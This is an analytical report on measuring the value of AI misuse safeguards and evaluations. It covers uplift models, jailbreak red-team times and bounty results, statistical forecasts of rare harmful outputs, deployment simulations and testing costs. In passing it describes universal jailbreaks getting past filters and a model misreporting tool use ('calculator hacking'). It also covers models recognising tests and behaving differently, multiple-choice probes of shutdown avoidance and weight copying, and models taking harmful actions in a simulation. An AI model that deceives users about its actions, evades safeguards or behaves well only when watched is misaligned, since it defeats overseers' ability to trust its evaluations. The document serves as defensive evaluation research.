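Suppose an attempt with the unprotected assistant takes exactly 60 days of work to succeed, and the time people persist before giving up is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days, so the same share of the remaining people gives up each day. Then e^(−60/30), or 13.5%, keep going long enough to succeed. A safeguard that adds 60 days lowers this to 1.8%, which cuts successes by 86%. One that adds five days lowers it to 11.5%, a cut of 15%.

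With exponential persistence, the cut depends only on the delay and the mean:

Cut in successes = 1 − e^(−delay/mean)

To achieve the 90% cut that the worked example assumes, the safeguard would have to add 69 days.

Real persistence probably has a longer tail. In Righetti's estimates, doubling the time roughly halves the number of would-be attackers who remain, so about 8% of those who put in one month keep going for a year. With exponential persistence and a mean of 30 days, only about one in 60,000 would. The two assumptions give very different values for the same delay:

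| Days added to a 60-day project | Cut if persistence is exponential | Cut if doubling the time halves the number left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2% |
| 5 | 15% | 8% |
| 21 | 50% | 26% |
| 60 | 86% | 50% |
| 180 | 99.8% | 75% |

Safeguards work best against people who were likely to give up anyway. The people most determined to misuse a model will wait out a long delay, and they may also be the most dangerous.

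Averaging the red team's times can also make a safeguard look better than it is. If half of all misusers need five extra days and the other half need 115, the mean delay is 60 days. With exponential persistence, successes fall by 57%, whereas they would fall by 86% if everybody needed 60 days. A developer should therefore use the whole range of red-team times in the model, as Clymer and colleagues do by treating E(r) as a random variable.

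The calculations so far assume that nobody can succeed without the assistant. In the worked example, the assistant doubles the chance of success, which corresponds to a project that takes 81 days without it and 60 with it. A five-day delay then removes about 30% of the successes that the assistant adds, because everyone the delay stops would also have failed without the assistant. Preventing those successes is worth about $307,000 a month, twice what the filter costs. The filter breaks even with a delay of a little over two days.

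Once the delay reaches 21 days, the assistant saves no time, and a misuser who knew this would work without it. In the equations, however, novices keep using the assistant however slow it becomes, so a 60-day delay makes the calculated risk lower than it would be if the assistant didn't exist.

### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model:

1. Nobody succeeds without spending at least two weeks on an attempt.
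2. A fixed number of attempts take place each year, evenly spread over time.
3. Attempts are independent of each other.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how long success takes.
5. Novices ask a protected assistant the same questions, in the same order, as they would ask an unprotected one.
6. Novices make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from making more.

They say that some of these are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing inputs so that the model overestimates the risk.

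The two-week minimum is reasonable for making a virus but wrong for fraud, where a single message can cause harm. Clymer and colleagues accept that their approach is hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm. The fixed number of requests per day also fits someone using a chatbot better than someone running an AI agent around the clock.

The number of attempts probably isn't fixed either, since strict safeguards may deter some people from trying. Attempts stop being independent once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, because everyone who reads about it then needs much less time. Besides saving time, the assistant might suggest a more damaging plan or make something possible that a novice would never have managed alone.

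The most doubtful assumption is that people keep asking the same questions. Someone who keeps getting refused will probably look up what they can elsewhere, try another AI model, and save their effort for the few questions that only this assistant can answer. The real delay is then shorter than the red team's curve suggests, so the estimate understates the risk unless the developer corrects for this.

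The equations also assume that persistence has the same distribution with and without safeguards. Refusals may frustrate people into quitting sooner, in which case the safeguards do more good than the model shows. But someone who has already spent a month on a project might keep going to avoid wasting that work, and the safeguards would then do less good than the model shows.

### Few discoveries, wide intervals

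Anthropic has published red-team results for four successive filter designs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues asked participants for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. They counted a weakness as serious if it answered more than five of them with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The intervals below are 95% Poisson intervals, which show the range of underlying rates that fit each count if discoveries happen independently and at a constant rate:

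| Design | Queries | Serious weaknesses | Per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Probe plus classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The rate falls by almost three-quarters from the first design to the last, but all four intervals overlap. If those two designs were equally weak, a split at least as lopsided as 13 weaknesses to 1 would still happen about 15% of the time. For the first two designs, the figure is about 25%. The evidence of improvement is stronger when the three newer designs are combined. Together they had eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries, and if they were as weak as the first design, a difference that large in their favour would happen less than 5% of the time.

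The true uncertainty is wider than the intervals because queries aren't independent. One skilled person may find several weaknesses, and a search that ends in one discovery can take thousands of queries. The tests also differed in which Claude models the filters protected, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments when it tested the cascade.

Larger tests would help, but only slowly. To show that the rate is probably below one in 100,000, a red team would have to make about 300,000 queries without finding anything, which would take around 2,600 hours at the pace of the last test.

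The time each discovery took is closer to the input the uplift model needs. Against the first design, participants found four attacks that got the model to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unprotected model gives. They reported that these took an average of 27 hours each. They found one such attack against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. The serious weaknesses in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the final system took 30.

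Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. By the same rule of thumb used for a sample with no harmful exchanges, the true rate could still be as high as one per 580 hours. That is an average of about 72 working days, well beyond the 21 at which the assistant in the small case stops being useful. But even at that rate, a person would have a 25% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within 21 working days.

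Whether testers find any successful attacks also depends on who the testers are. No participant in the bounty programme found a single attack that got past the cascade on every question and drew answers about as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

An earlier test by Sharma and colleagues shows two more problems with such figures. They invited 405 participants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Nobody found one in an estimated 4,720 hours, but the 90% interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so the effort is uncertain by a factor of more than two. The filter was also the early prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence about the much less strict filter that Anthropic considered practical to deploy.

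An attacker who gets past a filter doesn't always get the model's full ability. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues took two attacks that worked against filters of the first type and measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions under each. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%, so the second attack left little for a misuser to gain. But the researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less, and government testers already seem to have done so.

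### How long experts need

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* was published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, often in partnership with the companies that build it. The report says that the institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, and that the jailbroken systems give answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The report also compares two models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. Defeating the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new method.

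In the spring of 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

The uplift model gives a rough idea of what such times are worth. This table uses the small case with an 81-day project, an eight-hour working day and the worked example's $1 million of monthly harm. It assumes that the misuser is as fast as the red team and that one jailbreak is enough for all later requests:

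| Time to defeat the safeguards | Working days | Harm prevented per month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.02 | $1,400 |
| 7 hours | 0.9 | $57,000 |
| 27 hours | 3.4 | $213,000 |
| 100 hours | 12.5 | $682,000 |

A $150,000-a-month filter that delays people by seven hours costs more than the harm it prevents, even though it might stop nearly every attack in a test set. But the institute expects novices to need far longer than the seven hours experts took to develop a similar attack. If novices took three times as long, the filter would prevent about $168,000 of harm and just cover its cost. Whether the filter is worth having can therefore depend on how much slower novices are than experts, and the institute has tested only experts.

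Jailbreak times also vary greatly between subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute's red team, which Davies leads, attributes most of the differences to how much work companies put into their defences. A developer that measures the effort needed in biology, where defences are usually strongest, shouldn't assume that jailbreaks for fraud or cybercrime take as long.

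FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, measures attackers' effort in dollars. It ran 1,500 attacks built from publicly documented techniques against each of four leading models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks produced none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so finding one with this method would cost more than $14,200.

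That minimum may not stop a lone attacker. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with less than $30,000 to spend, so some novices could afford a search costing $14,200. The search also used only basic methods, and other people have succeeded where it failed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a later report of a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

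### False precision

Most of the uplift model's inputs are expert guesses, but its output is a single figure for yearly damage, which can look far more certain than those guesses. In the small case, changing only the assumption about persistence lowers the estimated effect of a 60-day delay from 86% to 50%. Nobody can run an experiment to find out how long people who want to cause a massacre would keep trying.

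Clymer and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They call their work a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They advise caution when a conclusion depends heavily on the model's details.

Their reply is convincing when a developer uses the model to compare two safeguards for the same assistant. The number of attempts and the damage per success are the same for both, so errors in those inputs don't change which one prevents more harm. The reply is less convincing for the model's intended purpose, which is to show that yearly risk stays below a fixed threshold. If attempts are ten times as common as the experts think, the true risk is ten times the estimate, and the developer may release an assistant that should have failed the test.

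A developer can guard against this by choosing pessimistic inputs, but the safety margins multiply. Doubling the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage makes the estimated risk eight times as high. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason. They leave to future research how to make such estimates reliable without large safety margins.

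## From a small test to a billion uses

A model that gives no harmful answer in 1,000 tests could still fail 0.3% of the time, which would mean 3 million failures in a billion exchanges of the same kind. The 0.3% comes from the rule of three (3/n for n tests), which also applies when a sample of exchanges contains no harmful ones. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. A model with a higher rate would probably have failed at least once.

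| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures in a billion exchanges at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 300 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

OpenAI applies the same rule in reverse to a test on about 100,000 public chat conversations. A behaviour has to occur in roughly 0.003% of answers for the test to have a 95% chance of showing it at least once.

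A best guess of the failure rate would be lower than the upper bound. One common estimate adds half a failure to the count, so a test of 1,000 with no failures gives a rate of 0.05%, or 500,000 failures in a billion uses. That figure comes almost entirely from the added half failure, because the test is too small to measure rates that low.

The bound applies only to prompts of the same kind as those tested, so if the 1,000 test prompts were harmful requests, it covers only harmful requests. The assistant in the worked example gets 1,000 of those a month, so a test with no failures would put the upper bound at about three harmful answers a month, not 3 million.

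### From pass or fail to a probability

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt once and give a harmful answer to the same prompt another time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open-weight models. When they took only the most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per question, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions and Qwen to 64%.

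A test that asks each question once throws this information away. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to forecast failures that the test never showed. Their method has five steps:

1. For each of m test prompts, estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the share of the model's answers that show the behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher score means a riskier prompt.
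3. Take the ten highest scores. Estimate the share S of all prompts that score at least as high as the i-th highest as i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points: log S = a·ψ + b.
5. Extend the line to the riskiest prompt in n, where S = 1/n. Its score is ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and its elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

(The paper prints the formula in the last step with the wrong sign in front of b. Anyone who copied it would forecast near-certain failure in the example below.)

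The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. The highest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which log S falls in a straight line as the score rises. They give an intuitive argument for this choice and then test whether it works.

The extended line gives three measures of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n requests. Behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each request gets one answer:

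Aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The cost-benefit formula requires the expected number of failures, which is the sum of the individual failure probabilities. Aggregate risk is more useful when a single failure would be a disaster.

### An example with ten scores

Suppose the developer in the worked example trains a new model that refuses almost every harmful request. It tests the model on 1,000 such requests and samples many answers to each. The ten riskiest requests get a harmful answer once in 100, 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 25,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 100,000 tries. If the developer had sampled only one answer to each request, it would have had about a 99% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

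The scores run from −1.53 down to −2.44, and the fitted line has a = −2.52 and b = −10.75. Treating the other 990 probabilities as zero, the forecast is:

| Harmful requests | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one | Expected harmful answers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one month) | 1% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 12,000 (one year) | 18% | 0.8 | 56% |
| 100,000 | 48% | 7 | 99.9% |
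| 1 million | 74% | 69 | almost 100% |
| 1 billion | 98% | 69,000 | almost 100% |

About one request in 118,000 would get a harmful answer more than half the time.

If the developer had averaged the ten measured probabilities over the 1,000 prompts, it would have expected 0.17 harmful answers a year instead of 0.8. About 95% of the forecast total comes from requests rarer than one in 1,000, the part of the line beyond the test data.

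With this model, the content filter is no longer worth its cost. The expected 0.8 harmful answers a year, at $1,000 each, do about $800 of damage, while the filter costs $1.8 million a year. The rule of three would have been enough to show this, since even its upper bound of 36 harmful answers a year means only $36,000 of damage. The more precise forecast would change the decision only if a harmful answer did between $50,000 and $2.2 million of damage on average.

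### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, had a model write 100,000 requests for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological tasks. They divided these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared forecast with outcome for four Claude models. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test results instead of a line to the top ten. They also tried the method on other measures and behaviours. The table converts their average logarithmic errors into factors:

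| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, one exact harmful sentence | 50 | 250 |
| Behaviour frequency, one revealing keyword | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, one exact harmful sentence | 20 | 300 |
| Worst-query risk, sampled answers with useful instructions | 1.5 | too little data |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 11 | 13,000 |

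In the first row, the average error on the logarithmic scale was 1.7 for the straight-line forecast and 2.4 for the log-normal baseline. The straight-line forecast came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For the average to reach 1.7, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these errors were about very small numbers, because a model hardly ever writes one exact sentence. Measured in percentage points, the average error was below two. The straight-line forecast was too low in 34% of cases and the log-normal baseline in 72%. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous, since they can lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

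The fourth row is closer to what a developer wants to know. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of the instructions. When no test request succeeded more than half the time but some request in the larger set did, the forecast predicted this in 75% of cases.

The misaligned choices came from multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives the model, and asked how often the model would pick the bad option. The small errors in worst-query risk are less impressive than they look, because with only two options the probabilities are often large, and a forecast can't overestimate a probability of 60% by a factor of ten. When no system prompt in the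 test set had raised the probability of the bad option above 50%, the error rose to a factor of 1.5. Answers to such questions may also differ from what a model does in real work.

### Where the line breaks down

Ten points are so few that missing one can change the forecast a lot. Suppose the test set in the example had missed the riskiest request, and the new tenth-highest request got a harmful answer once in 150,000 tries. The forecast for the riskiest of 12,000 requests would fall from 18% to 7%. The estimated share of requests that get a harmful answer more than half the time would fall by a factor of nine, to about one in a million.

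The method also has not been tested at anything close to a billion uses. In their tests, Jones and colleagues extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six. They expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but checking this would require millions or billions of test requests.

Forecasts did badly in an independent test that extrapolated much less far. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, to forecast how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven open-weight models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 and their forecast was about 60 times too low.

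Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three sources. Noise from the small number of points tends to push the forecast up. Curvature in the tail can push it either way. A rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test set pushes it down, possibly by a lot. Suppose one harmful request in 5,000 is written in a code that gets a harmful answer half the time. A test set of 1,000 requests has an 82% chance of containing no coded ones. A year's 12,000 requests would contain 2.4 coded ones on average and these would produce 1.2 harmful answers, more than the 0.8 that the line predicts for all requests together.

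They propose changing the model so that its failures follow the line more closely. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In two artificial settings, the squared error fell by factors of 14 and 60, and the worst failures also became less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems.

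Small changes in wording can also greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one question, the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rephrasing. A developer that tests each question in only one wording can therefore badly misjudge the question's risk.

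People trying to misuse a model will look for wording that works and repeat it, as they do against a filter. But Jones and colleagues assume that deployment requests come from the same distribution as the test requests and that nobody adapts to the model. Their forecast therefore suits accidental failures and careless misuse better than determined attacks. For those attacks, the hours a red team needs to break the model are a better guide.

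### Cheaper measurements of rare answers

Measuring elicitation probabilities is expensive even without an adversary. If a prompt produces one harmful answer in 10,000, a developer needs 100,000 samples to see about ten. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes it more likely to comply, sample answers from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

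The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, and about 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial systems. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another way to measure such probabilities and suggests using the results as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecast.

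Angell and colleagues also used their estimates for 30% of the 7,725 rephrased questions to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and the prediction was close. This was an easy test, though, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first, and a random split puts versions of nearly every question in both groups.

### Forecasts checked after launch

OpenAI has compared forecasts of a model's bad behaviour with what happened in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next answer, and an automated grader checked it for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The share of bad answers was the forecast. After launch, the same grader checked real traffic, so any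 systematic mistakes should affect both figures in much the same way.

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
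| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

(In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.)

The forecasts were usually right about the direction of large changes. Over three launches, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the forecasts got the direction right for 12 of them. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that caused failures in the past, got it right for seven.

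The forecasts were less accurate about the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the observed rate. Assuming that the previous model's rates would continue puts 13 of 20 within that range, and on the researchers' main statistical measure the forecasts were no better than that assumption. The other five forecasts were all too low, including the one for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. At the worked example's billion exchanges a month, the forecast rate for extremist content would mean 13,000 bad answers, while the observed rate would mean 46,000.

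The researchers froze these forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but they had improved the method after GPT-5.4's release. The forecasts they registered before the release didn't beat the previous model's rates either. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, especially in how the model's answers were generated. Williams and colleagues estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences. They say they have since fixed the part of the system they suspect was mainly responsible.

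Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is in a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, extrapolating from a conventional evaluation would give an overly optimistic estimate.

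Outsiders can try the same method with public conversations. Using WildChat instead of recent ChatGPT traffic raised the average error across three models from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions from the public data correctly identified the worse-behaved of two models about 64% of the time, so they are a weak guide to small differences between models.

Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of 1 million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%, yet it would happen 100 times a month in the worked example. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this later, as a developer can do with filter scores when estimating the base rate. Even that wouldn't reveal a failure that depends on a feature the previous model didn't have, because none of the old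 conversations would have used it.

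## What evaluations and red-teaming are worth

A test of an AI model is worth paying for only if some result would change what somebody does. The $50,000 evaluation was therefore worthless to a developer that would install the filter regardless of the result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) proves this for companies that monitor and repair an agent in use.

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after a test instead of before it:

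Value of information = lowest expected cost without the test − expected cost with the best response to each result

This is the most that a decision-maker should pay for the test.

### A $5 million decision

Suppose the developer in the worked example has trained a new model. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it without safeguards would cause a loss of $100 million. Safeguards cost $5 million and would prevent the whole loss.

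Without a test, an unprotected release has an expected cost of 10% × $100 million = $10 million, so the developer should install the safeguards for $5 million. Now suppose a test detects 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones:

| Model and result | Chance | Best response | Cost | Share of expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, flagged | 8% | Safeguards | $5 million | $0.40 million |
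| Safe, flagged | 9% | Safeguards | $5 million | $0.45 million |
| Dangerous, cleared | 2% | Unprotected release | $100 million | $2.00 million |
| Safe, cleared | 81% | Unprotected release | $0 | $0 |

The test lowers the expected cost from $5 million to $2.85 million, so it is worth up to $2.15 million. A flag raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 47%, and a clean result lowers it to 2.4%. Safeguards are worth their cost only when that chance is above 5%, so they are justified after a flag but not after a clean result. A perfect test would lower the expected cost to $0.5 million and be worth $4.5 million.

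If the model were 60% likely to be dangerous, the same test would be worth nothing. A clean result would still leave a 25% chance of danger, and the developer would install the safeguards anyway. The value of the test depends heavily on this starting estimate:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with the test | Value of the test | Value of a perfect test |
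|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.50 million | $0.50 million | $0 | $0.48 million |
| 2% | $2.00 million | $0.97 million | $1.03 million | $1.90 million |
| 5% | $5.00 million | $1.68 million | $3.32 million | $4.75 million |
| 10% | $5.00 million | $2.85 million | $2.15 million | $4.50 million |
| 20% | $5.00 million | $5.00 million | $0 | $4.00 million |
| 60% | $5.00 million | $5.00 million | $0 | $2.00 million |

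The test is worth most when the chance that the model is dangerous is 5%, where the developer has no reason to prefer either choice. It is worth nothing when that chance is below about 0.7% or above about 19%. Someone who thinks the model is almost certainly safe and someone who thinks it is probably dangerous can therefore agree that the test is a waste of money.

All of this assumes that the developer would make the best choice without a test. If it would otherwise have released the model without safeguards, the test lowers the expected cost by $7.15 million, but installing the safeguards without testing would have saved $5 million of that.

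A finding is also worth more when engineers can't fix everything. In an example from Zhang and Esposito, one of two possible faults will cause a loss of 10 unless it is repaired, but nobody knows which one. Each repair costs 1. If there is time for both repairs, knowing which fault is real saves one unnecessary repair, so the information is worth 1. If there is time for only one, guessing would pick the wrong fault half the time, for an expected loss of 5, so the information is worth 5.

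### What tests cost

Most published costs are for running benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Most benchmarks measure general ability rather than danger, but a safety test in which an agent works for hours uses computing power in the same way. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks cost about $40,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800.

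Harder tasks cost more to run. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), it costs about $9,500 to test one agent on PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce 20 research papers. *AutoformBench* (2026) ran nine models on 341 tasks in advanced mathematics for $125,606, and 62% of the money went on failed runs.

One run of each task is rarely enough, because agents often succeed once and fail the next time. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Developers also repeat tests as they change a model. *EarlyEval* (2026) notes that a pass over one software benchmark can cost more than $2,200, and a development cycle may include dozens of passes.

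People usually cost more than computing power. This table combines quantities from real tests with invented wages of $100 an hour for experts and $25 an hour for trial participants:

| Item | Quantity | Cost | When it recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent benchmarks | One model, nine benchmarks, eight repeats | $36,000 | Every model |
| Expert red-teaming | 1,736 hours | $174,000 | Every major change to the safeguards |
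| Bounty | One prize for a universal jailbreak | $15,000 | Every success |
| Human-uplift trial | 153 people, 20 hours a week for eight weeks | $612,000 | Every few models |

Participants spent the 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's newest filter, and the $15,000 is the top prize in an earlier test. The trial is the same size as the 2025 laboratory study of novices, but the 20 hours a week are a guess. The total is about $836,000, 94% of it wages, and excludes laboratory space, materials and supervision. If the tests together were as accurate as the one in the example, a developer could pay this total with less than half of the $2.15 million.

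When a developer pays only for successful attacks, a bounty looks cheaper than it is because most of the cost falls on people who try and fail. A regulator would count their time, which at $100 an hour could be worth far more than the prize.

Delay can cost more than anything in the table. If a new model would earn $50 million a month, a delay of little more than a day costs the developer as much as the $2.15 million. A developer can avoid most of the delay by testing early versions during training, but then has to check that the results still apply to the finished model. As with cancelled subscriptions, society loses less from a delay than the developer does.

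### Costs that come once and costs that come back

Writing the tasks, recruiting experts and building a secure test environment are largely one-off costs. If they come to $600,000 and each model costs another $50,000 to test, testing the first model costs $650,000 in total, but the average over ten models is $110,000 each. So a test that is too expensive for one release may be good value for a developer with many releases, or for an institute that tests models from several companies.

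Spending more up front can also make later tests cheaper. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes a method that selects a few informative questions for each model. Setting it up takes the equivalent of 68 full evaluations, because 17 models first have to answer every question at four settings. The savings cover that cost after about 70 evaluations, so the method is reasonable for a large developer that tests every version of a model, but not for a university group that tests five.

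Monitoring a model in use is a recurring cost. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews. The company paid human raters $7,806 a month to score recordings. By September 2026, it was getting about 428 fewer complaints a month than expected from earlier ratios. If each complaint costs $100 to handle, the monitoring would have to cause at least 18% of that reduction to pay for itself. The study can't show whether it did, because every part of the service was monitored.

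Their model also gives a rule for how often to test again. If sampling error is small, the best interval is:

h = √(2c / κq)

Here c is the cost of one round of tests, and κq is the rate at which the expected loss from relying on old results grows. Suppose a round costs $40,000 and each week without a new test adds $5,000 to the weekly expected loss. The developer should test every four weeks. If a round cost four times as much, the developer should test half as often.

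The interviewing agent changed even when the company's records showed no update. After about five weeks without a test, the company could no longer have known whether the agent had changed as much as it did in the largest measured update. That estimate is very uncertain, ranging from one to 21 weeks.

Large developers can afford these bills, but many outsiders can't. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that a single coding benchmark costs thousands of dollars to run on some models, which can be a heavy burden for small academic groups. An independent test benefits the developer and the public much more than the tester, so without outside funding there will probably be fewer tests than their value to society would justify.

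### Results that don't change the decision

A test loses its value once every new model gets the same result. For example, now that o3 has matched a top team on the virology test, a developer learns little when another model does the same. The developer then needs a harder test, which usually costs more.

*AutoformBench* spent almost $30,000 on 59 tasks that none of the nine models solved. Such tasks don't help rank the models, but in a test of dangerous abilities, failing them is grounds for releasing a model.

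A model's failure on an evaluation shows that it lacks an ability only if it had a fair chance to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* shows that a limit on computing power can hide abilities. Models could solve about 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the length of task that the best models could reliably complete from roughly two hours of human work to 14.

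At an illustrative $5 per million tokens, raising the limit on each of 78 tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens costs up to $18,500 more. In the $5 million decision, each extra percentage point of dangerous models detected is worth $95,000, so the higher limit would pay for itself if it raised detection by 0.2 points. More spending doesn't always help. The institute found no gain on a set of health questions once models had their usual budget, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a web-browsing agent that cost nine times as much as a rival and scored slightly lower.

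Models that recognise tests are a more serious problem. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught behave well because they recognise it, detection falls from 80% to 40%. A clean result then leaves a 6.9% chance of danger, which is too high for an unprotected release, so the test is worth nothing. A developer that doesn't know about the problem will still trust a clean result. Its expected cost is $6.65 million, which is $1.65 million more than without the test.

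Checking whether models notice that they are being tested can be cheap. Repeating the experiments in *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures this, cost $2,627 in computing charges. Making tests more realistic costs more. The experiments in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cost about $200,000. Spending that much would still be a bargain for the developer in the example if it restored the detection rate to 80%.

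Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic simulated an incident in which an earlier model had attacked real systems, and tested two newer models in the simulation. The newer models took harmful actions at what the company calls "concerning rates", but only after stating that their environment was simulated. It is hard to know whether they would do the same if they believed the systems were real.

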